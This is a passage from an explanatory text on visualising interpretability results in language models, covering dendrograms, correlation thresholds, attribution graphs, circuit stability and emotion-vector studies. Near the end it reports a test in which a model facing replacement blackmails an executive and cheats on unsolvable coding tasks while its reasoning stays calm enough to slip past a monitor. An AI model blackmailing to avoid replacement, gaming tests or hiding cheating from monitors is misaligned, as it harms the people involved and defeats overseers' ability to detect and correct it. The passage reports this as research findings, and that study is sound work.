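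*Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (2014) describes a trade-off in choosing a colour scale. Increasing saturation helps readers estimate an amount, while a rainbow scale helps them tell groups apart. Using colour for the group and dot size for the amount avoids this trade-off.

### Dendrograms

Under average linkage, the six points join at heights of 2, 3.2 and 7.1. The order of the leaves means much less than these heights, because swapping the two branches at any join doesn't change the tree. The six leaves can be drawn in 32 orders, and in some of them B is next to F, even though no two points are farther apart. Elman's tree of 29 words can be drawn in about 268 million orders.

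The tree also leaves out most of the distances. The nine distances between the two groups range from 4.1 to 10, but the tree replaces them all with a single height of 7.1. Readers can see from the matrix, but not from the tree, that C lies closer to the other group than A and B do.

Colour can make weak groups look definite. SciPy, a widely used software library, by default colours the branches that join below 70% of the tree's height, so almost any data set gets coloured groups. A dendrogram should have a labelled height axis and a caption that names the linkage rule. If each branch were also labelled with how often its group reappeared under resampling, readers could see which branches to trust.

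### Ordered matrices

A matrix plot can show the distance between every pair of items, but readers can see groups only if their members are next to each other. If A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another, ordering the rows and columns A, D, B, E, C, F turns the two blocks into a chequered pattern.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified the connections that GPT-2 small relied on to make a verb agree with its subject for each of 1,000 prompts. They then plotted a matrix of how much these connections overlapped between every two prompts. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups with substantial overlap inside each group and almost none between them. A UMAP plot of the same prompts also showed two clusters, but it didn't show how little their connections overlapped.

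Sorting a matrix by clustering the data it shows tends to produce blocks even from noise, because clustering puts the largest chance correlations side by side. To test for this, one can choose the order using half of the inputs and calculate the colours from the other half. The colour scale for correlations should run from −1 to 1, since a scale stretched to fit the data can make a correlation of 0.1 look strong.

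### How the threshold makes the graph

With the six points, three reasonable thresholds lead to three different conclusions:

| Join points closer than | Links | What the diagram shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | Two pairs and two isolated points |
| 3.5 | 6 | Two separate triangles |
| 4.5 | 8 | One connected group |

When the links are correlations, a low threshold also lets in chance. Suppose 1,000 units are entirely unrelated and a researcher records each of them on 100 inputs. There are 499,500 pairs, and their correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the activations follow a bell curve, the expected number of links is:

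| Keep correlations larger in size than | Links by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,200 |
| 0.4 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |

At a threshold of 0.3, each unit has 2.4 links on average. In a random graph, that is enough to connect nearly 90% of the units into a single group, which a community-detection algorithm would then divide. Increasing the number of inputs to 10,000 would leave practically no chance links at this threshold if the inputs were independent. But tokens from the same document aren't independent, so 10,000 tokens from 100 documents may be equivalent to far fewer independent inputs.

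Researchers can use shuffled data to choose a correlation threshold that suits the sample. They shuffle each unit's activations separately across the inputs, recalculate all the correlations and count the links above the threshold. If the shuffled data have 19 links above 0.4 and the real data have 1,900, chance probably accounts for about 1% of the real links. For text, shuffling whole documents is better because it keeps the dependence between neighbouring tokens.

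Another remedy is to keep only links that reappear on new inputs. Of the 1,200 chance links at a threshold of 0.3, about three would exceed it again on 100 new inputs. Resampling the original 100 inputs is a much weaker test, because a chance correlation of 0.35 in those inputs would still exceed 0.3 in roughly 70% of the resamples. Printing the diagram at several thresholds, with the dots in the same places, also shows readers which groups depend on the threshold.

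### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a node-link diagram of how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its arrows represent estimated effects rather than correlations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that most later work follows.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of rebuilding an activation. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

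Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder creates the replacement model. The research model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original answered them correctly but with less than 80% confidence, but the two models still disagree too often for the replacement to substitute for the original.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and the factors that rescale activations. They also add error terms to correct the transcoder's mistakes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the resulting model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the features are accurate, because the error terms would produce it even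 with a bad transcoder.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. The arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where *a* is the strength of the source and *w* is the effect of one unit of that strength on the target. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. For example, if a feature receives 2 from one feature, −0.5 from another and 0.5 from an error node, its input is 2. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so nobody can trace that part of the input any further back.

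In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions. Those features then lead to one that promotes "DAG".

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the arrows, rescale those entering each node to add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix *A*. The influence of one node on another is the total over all paths between them, where the strength of a path is the product of its arrows:

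$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

In the example above, the rescaled arrow weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the feature supplies half of the input to the output node, the first source has an influence of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 along that path. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that works against the answer can rank as highly as one that supports it.

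The effect of the threshold is large. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these figures, where completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens still in the graph, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
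| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", the boxes in their simplified diagrams. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters for the acronym, so they share a box. Grouping is needed partly because of feature splitting. No feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during".

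Automatic clustering didn't produce the groups that Ameisen and colleagues needed, and they admit that grouping is subjective. A box labelled "say a sport" is therefore an interpretation, and different researchers could draw different boxes. *ADAG* (2026) describes such groups automatically. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping itself. It also compares interventions on its groups with interventions on the same number of random features from the same layers, and this comparison is a useful check on any box.

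### How much the graphs account for

Completeness gives partial credit for each node. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. This score is usually lower because losses build up along a path. If every node received 80% of its input from features or tokens, 0.8³, or about 51%, of the influence would remain after three steps.

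In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are much smaller models.

These numbers don't apply to the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much those diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". A caption shouldn't give the full graph's score as if it described the simplified diagram.

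The method fails completely on some prompts. In a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Because the method freezes attention, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to a particular earlier word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph for the next word shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The graph also omits inactive features, though a model may answer a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" features.

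### Checking the arrows

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing a group of features in the original model, usually to the negative of its normal strength, and checking whether later groups and the answer change as the arrows indicate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path handles the last digit and others the approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

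Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first feature. Some of this agreement is expected because, with attention frozen, direct arrows and interventions depend on the same fixed weights, so their results will almost always match. Only indirect effects, where A changes B and B then changes C, really test the graph. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

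In a broader comparison of the local replacement model with the original, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after a disturbance, but the differences grew over later layers. Readers can therefore trust a short chain of arrows more than a long one.

### Replications

In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organisations reviewed the existing replications. These had reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. The graphs were generally sensible, but error nodes often blocked the important paths. The reviewers also stressed that a graph records one computation, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

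Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a particularly good test because earlier work had explained much of the behaviour. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to predict a later year. The earlier study had found units that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire's graph also contained relevant features, but the most influential one promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, another worked only when that year was 11, and a fairly influential one promoted small numbers. The researchers built the graph from a single prompt and didn't group its features, so averaging over many starting years might give a clearer result.

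*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator and uses each graph to explain one feature instead of a whole picture. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that handle both images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final diagram.

### How much discovered circuits vary

Researchers also search for circuits, the sets of connections a model needs for a whole task. A circuit is often drawn like a wiring diagram, usually with attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the nodes. Two runs of the search can give noticeably different drawings.

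Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated a popular search method on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the links found in different runs:

| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Inputs resampled with replacement | 0.56 |
| New inputs from the same source | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

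The last figure leaves out one of the three tasks, so the rows aren't fully comparable. Settings could matter even more. On a task about years, the search found 10 links in the chat version of Llama with one configuration and 28 with another, and only three links were in both circuits. The two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of inputs. On another task, identifying the person who receives something in a story, the circuits' outputs differed from the model's at least 69% of the time, so variation among them may reflect the search more than the model.

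Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This fixed threshold doesn't account for size, and circuits that keep more of the links overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each keep a share *p* of the links have an expected overlap of about *p*/(2 − *p*), which is 0.03 if they keep 5% of the links and 0.33 if they keep half. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accounts for this by comparing discovered circuits with random ones of the same size, and reports an instability of 0.27 for the discovered circuits and 0.42 for the random ones on one model and task.

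Two circuit diagrams with different links can represent the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuits that five Pythia models use to copy a repeated sequence, and ran separate searches for common and rare tokens. The 75 circuits looked specialised, but links found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the links shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also found different links, presumably because the model has several routes for the same information and the search keeps whichever scores slightly higher.

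This explanation doesn't cover every case. The two groups of templates that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 had almost no links in common, and a circuit averaged over both could misdescribe each. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In fewer than half, a circuit found on one variant worked on all the others. Overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. Its median was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. The practical test is to run each circuit on the other's inputs, keeping only the links the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that the common shortcut of keeping every link from a selected node could raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

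A summary of a circuit can be more stable than its individual links. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples of examples had overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the steering directions built from them had average cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. Drawing individual links is therefore a stronger claim than drawing only the average direction.

### Charts that show stability

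A histogram of reappearance probability shows stability most clearly. It has one peak if every feature returns in about three quarters of the runs, but two if some features always return and the rest never do, even when the average is the same.

A cumulative curve is better for comparing layers or methods, because several curves fit on the same axes. For each cut-off from 0 to 1, it shows the share of features that return at least that often, so readers can choose their own cut-off. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) draws a similar curve for the links in attribution graphs. Parekh prunes one graph with 25 combinations of thresholds, records the share of pruned graphs that contain each link, and plots how many links remain as the required share rises. The links present in every pruned graph form a consensus graph about 40 times smaller than all the pruned graphs combined.

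In a separate test with 20 prompts, Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer. This had 57% of the effect of copying all the nodes, compared with 20% for random nodes. The consensus nodes are sensible to draw because they depend less on the choice of threshold, but a new prompt or a retrained transcoder could still change them.

Either chart needs a chance baseline, drawn as a second histogram or curve. The baseline can come from randomly rotated dictionaries for features and from shuffled data for correlation links. If each of 20 runs kept a random 5% of 10,000 links, about 750 links would appear in three or more runs, but practically none in ten or more. Without the baseline, readers could mistake three appearances in 20 runs for a sign of stability.

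The caption should also give the number of runs, because a small number blurs the histogram. The runs may fall into groups, as the templates did for Wu and colleagues. A matrix of the overlap between each pair of runs will reveal such groups, while a histogram would show only many moderately stable links.

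## Reporting the result: two published studies examined

A reader who sees only a study's final figure has to trust many earlier choices, such as what the researchers recorded, how they grouped it, and which runs and examples they printed. Two studies of language models show how these choices affect which conclusions a figure can support. The first uses only a map, while the second combines maps with interventions.

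### Recording susceptibilities

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted how a small language model responds to different kinds of token and tracked how the plot changed during training. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which move information between tokens, and no feed-forward block.

Instead of activations, the researchers recorded susceptibilities, the measure that *Towards Spectroscopy* used for its clusters. A susceptibility relates one head to the prediction of one token. The researchers make small random changes to the model's weights and track the average loss over all text, *L*, and the loss on the token in question, ℓ. (The loss is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability.) In simplified form, the susceptibility of a token to head *C* is

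$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Delta L_C,\ \ell - L\big)$$

where Δ*L*ᶜ is the rise in the average loss due to changes in that head alone.

Suppose three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise ℓ − *L* by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. The changes worsen the prediction of this token more than predictions in general, so the head probably helps to predict the token. Wang and colleagues call this "expression". If ℓ − *L* had fallen by the same amounts, the susceptibility would be +0.013, which they call "suppression".

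The model has 16 heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities. The researchers calculated them for 20,000 tokens from each of 13 data sets, including computer code, patents, emails and mathematics problems, which gave a matrix with 260,000 rows and 16 columns. They standardised the columns and ran UMAP with 45 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1. Because every data set contributes the same number of tokens, the number of dots of one kind doesn't show how common that kind of token is in ordinary text.

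### The serpent and its fin

The plot is long and thin, and Wang and colleagues call it the "rainbow serpent". They coloured the dots by eight patterns they had defined beforehand, such as numbers, brackets, word beginnings and word endings. The categories are these labels and the regions the researchers noticed in the plot, because they didn't run a clustering algorithm.

The serpent's long axis runs from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress. It follows the first principal component, which explains 95.2% of the variance. If that figure comes from the standardised columns, the susceptibilities of any two heads correlate at about 0.95 on average, so a single number accounts for most of the difference between tokens. The spread along the second component is a sixth as large, but a UMAP plot doesn't necessarily preserve this proportion.

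Word endings lie along the serpent's "back" and induction tokens along its "belly". An induction token completes a pair from earlier in the text, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". Between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent became thicker and the two groups separated. Widths in a UMAP plot mean little, but the researchers also found that the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, which is better evidence. This component's weights on the heads also point to the circuit for copying repeated text. The heads linked to copying have the largest weights in the first layer, where most weights are positive, and the least negative weights in the second, where most are negative. Other measures show the circuit forming at about the same time. This is the best-supported part of the map, but it confirms something already known.

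The "spacing fin", which was new, consists of spaces, newlines and similar tokens that follow other spacing tokens, and the runs of spacing tend to get longer towards its edge. The researchers also show, without using UMAP, that the average susceptibilities change with the length of the run. They suggest that the model has some structure for counting spaces, though they can't explain how it works. A head that responds to the share of spaces in the recent text could produce the same ordering without counting anything. One could test the claim by disabling the heads that respond most strongly and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting where a run of spaces ends.

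The fin is also very small in the original space. It isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which account for 98.4% of the variance, so whatever separates it lies mostly in the remaining 1.6%. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer UMAP, which is fair if the aim is to notice minor structure. But someone who sees only the UMAP plot would think the fin is a major part of the model. The susceptibilities are estimates from random sampling, and Wang and colleagues don't report how the sampling error compares with that 1.6%. Random error alone wouldn't sort the tokens by the number of preceding spaces, so the fin is probably real.

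### Settings and training seeds

Wang and colleagues redrew the plot with neighbour counts from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any structure that didn't appear every time. This is a stricter check than most studies make. They also varied the minimum distance from 0 to 0.5 and saw no substantial differences.

They don't report a plot of random data. The plot from step 900 partly makes up for this, because it shows a thin body with mixed colours, so the method doesn't produce stripes from every matrix of this kind. Shuffling each column separately would be a weak baseline, since it would destroy the dominant first component and could never produce a serpent. Plotting random points with the same covariance matrix would show whether UMAP adds fins to a long, thin shape.

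The researchers repeated the analysis on three more models, trained from different starting weights with the data in a different order. By eye, the four final plots look very similar, with the same colours in the same places and a fin in each, even though different heads do the copying. As the fin developed during training, a group of spacing tokens broke away from the body in two of the four models but not in the other two. The training recipe therefore seems to produce a fin reliably, though the fin doesn't always develop in the same way.

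The study gives no score for this similarity. One could pass the same tokens through all four models and measure how many of each token's nearest neighbours are the same across models. Repeating this after removing the first component would be important, since the models could otherwise agree closely just because they express and suppress the same tokens overall.

### Extracting emotion vectors

The second study looks for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the findings. Many details of the method come from *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), in which Hollowell repeated the geometric part of the study on Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had released neither its code nor its texts, so Hollowell generated new texts from the published prompts.

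The extraction had four steps:

1. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 12 stories for each word on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers, averaging over each story from the 50th token onwards.
3. For each emotion, they averaged over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Every emotion has the same topics, so the topics largely cancel out.
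4. They removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, taking enough of them to cover half of that variance.

This method produces one vector for each of the 171 emotion words even if the network distinguishes far fewer emotions, so the number of vectors doesn't show how many it distinguishes. In Gemma, for example, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.987. The method also can't find emotions that aren't on the list.

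### Evidence from the geometry

Anthropic's researchers grouped the vectors into ten families with k-means and displayed them with UMAP. They also ran PCA and compared the components with human ratings of 45 of the words. The first component correlated with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal (how activated or calm it is) at 0.66.

Each dot in these plots is an average over 1,200 stories, so a reader can't see how much individual stories overlap. Elman's tree had the same limitation, and the warning about it applies here too. Stories about fear and panic use similar words, which could make their averages similar before the network does much with them. Hollowell tested this by averaging the embeddings of the words in the stories, without running any of Gemma's layers:

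| | Word embeddings only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| First component's correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component's correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

Much of the valence pattern is therefore already present in the word embeddings, while most of the arousal pattern appears only after the network has processed them. The embeddings are also a product of training, so this baseline measures what the layers add but cannot measure the effect of training.

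Shuffling the human ratings 5,000 times never gave a correlation as high as either of those at layer 31. Hollowell still doesn't count the arousal axis as replicated, because it depends on the word list. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second component and arousal fell to 0.43. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that one component captures valence well, while arousal is spread over several. The label "arousal" is therefore accurate only for a particular word list and layer.

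The ten families are less certain than the valence axis. Over 50 k-means seeds on Gemma, the average adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.69, and the lowest was 0.47. The average agreement with Anthropic's families for Claude was 0.66, so the families differ only slightly more between the two models than between two runs on Gemma. Joy, anger and fear matched best. Arguments shouldn't depend on the boundaries between families, although Hollowell's test can't show how stable those boundaries are in Claude.

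Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, provide a check that doesn't rely on stories by Claude. They used Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, and treated two emotions as far apart if a classifier could easily distinguish their activations. Maps drawn from these distances agreed with human ratings of valence and arousal better than shuffled labels did in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. However, they built the maps only from comments whose emotion the model had named correctly when asked, about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. This selection favours activations that fit the human labels.

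The example passages need similar care, because a figure that shows only apt ones would hide a vector's strong responses to unrelated text. Anthropic reports that each vector is most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. In Gemma, Hollowell found that most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and one passage that ranked highly for both came from a patent for a combustion engine. For about half of the vectors, the most active token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. The same was true of 66% of random directions, so the emotion vectors do favour meaningful words.

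### Evidence from the interventions

None of the plots shows that Claude uses the vectors. For that, Anthropic's researchers added vectors to the model's activations and observed its behaviour.

In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, some appealing and some repugnant. Adding a vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

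Another experiment used the blackmail test described earlier, in which the model learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without intervention, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail.

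The "desperate" and "calm" vectors also had these effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly. With "desperate" added, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a monitor that looked for emotional language would have missed the cheating.

The differences between emotions show that the effect depends on which emotion is added, but not how much desperation contributes when nobody intervenes. The "desperate" vector becomes more active as the model decides to blackmail, but this is a correlation. A more direct test would be to remove the vector at that point and measure how far the blackmail rate falls below 22%.

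The interventions also don't validate the map, because adding the "desperate" vector would have had exactly the same effect if k-means had put it in another family. To test the families, one could add many vectors of equal length and check whether members of the same family have more similar effects than members of different ones. Valence has more support, since pleasant emotions as a group shifted the model's choices in the same direction. Choi and Weber also report that, in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steering models along the valence and arousal axes themselves changed how often they refused requests or flattered users.

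### What must accompany a figure

The following information belongs in the caption, or in a note that the caption points to:

1. The exact network, layer and sample. The blackmail rates come from an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails anyone. The caption should also say what one dot represents and how many inputs it averages.

2. The method and its settings, including any centring, scaling or removal of directions. Numbers should agree throughout. According to Hollowell, Anthropic's paper gives the first two components 26% and 15% of the variance in one caption but 27% and 14% on the axes.

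3. The number of runs, and what changed between them. For interventions, this means the number of trials at each strength. With 100 trials per setting, a rise from 22% to 30% could easily be chance.

4. The matching rule for any claim that a category returned. If the researchers compared plots by eye, the caption should say so.

5. The chance baseline and its result, preferably drawn beside the real data with the same settings.

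6. How the researchers chose the examples. "The top 20 passages" and "passages selected from the top 20" are different claims.

7. Which features of the picture carry meaning. For the serpent, these are the colours and which dots are neighbours, but not the thickness of the body or the size of the fin. The printed serpent is also one view of a three-dimensional layout, so dots that overlap on the page may be far apart in the layout itself.
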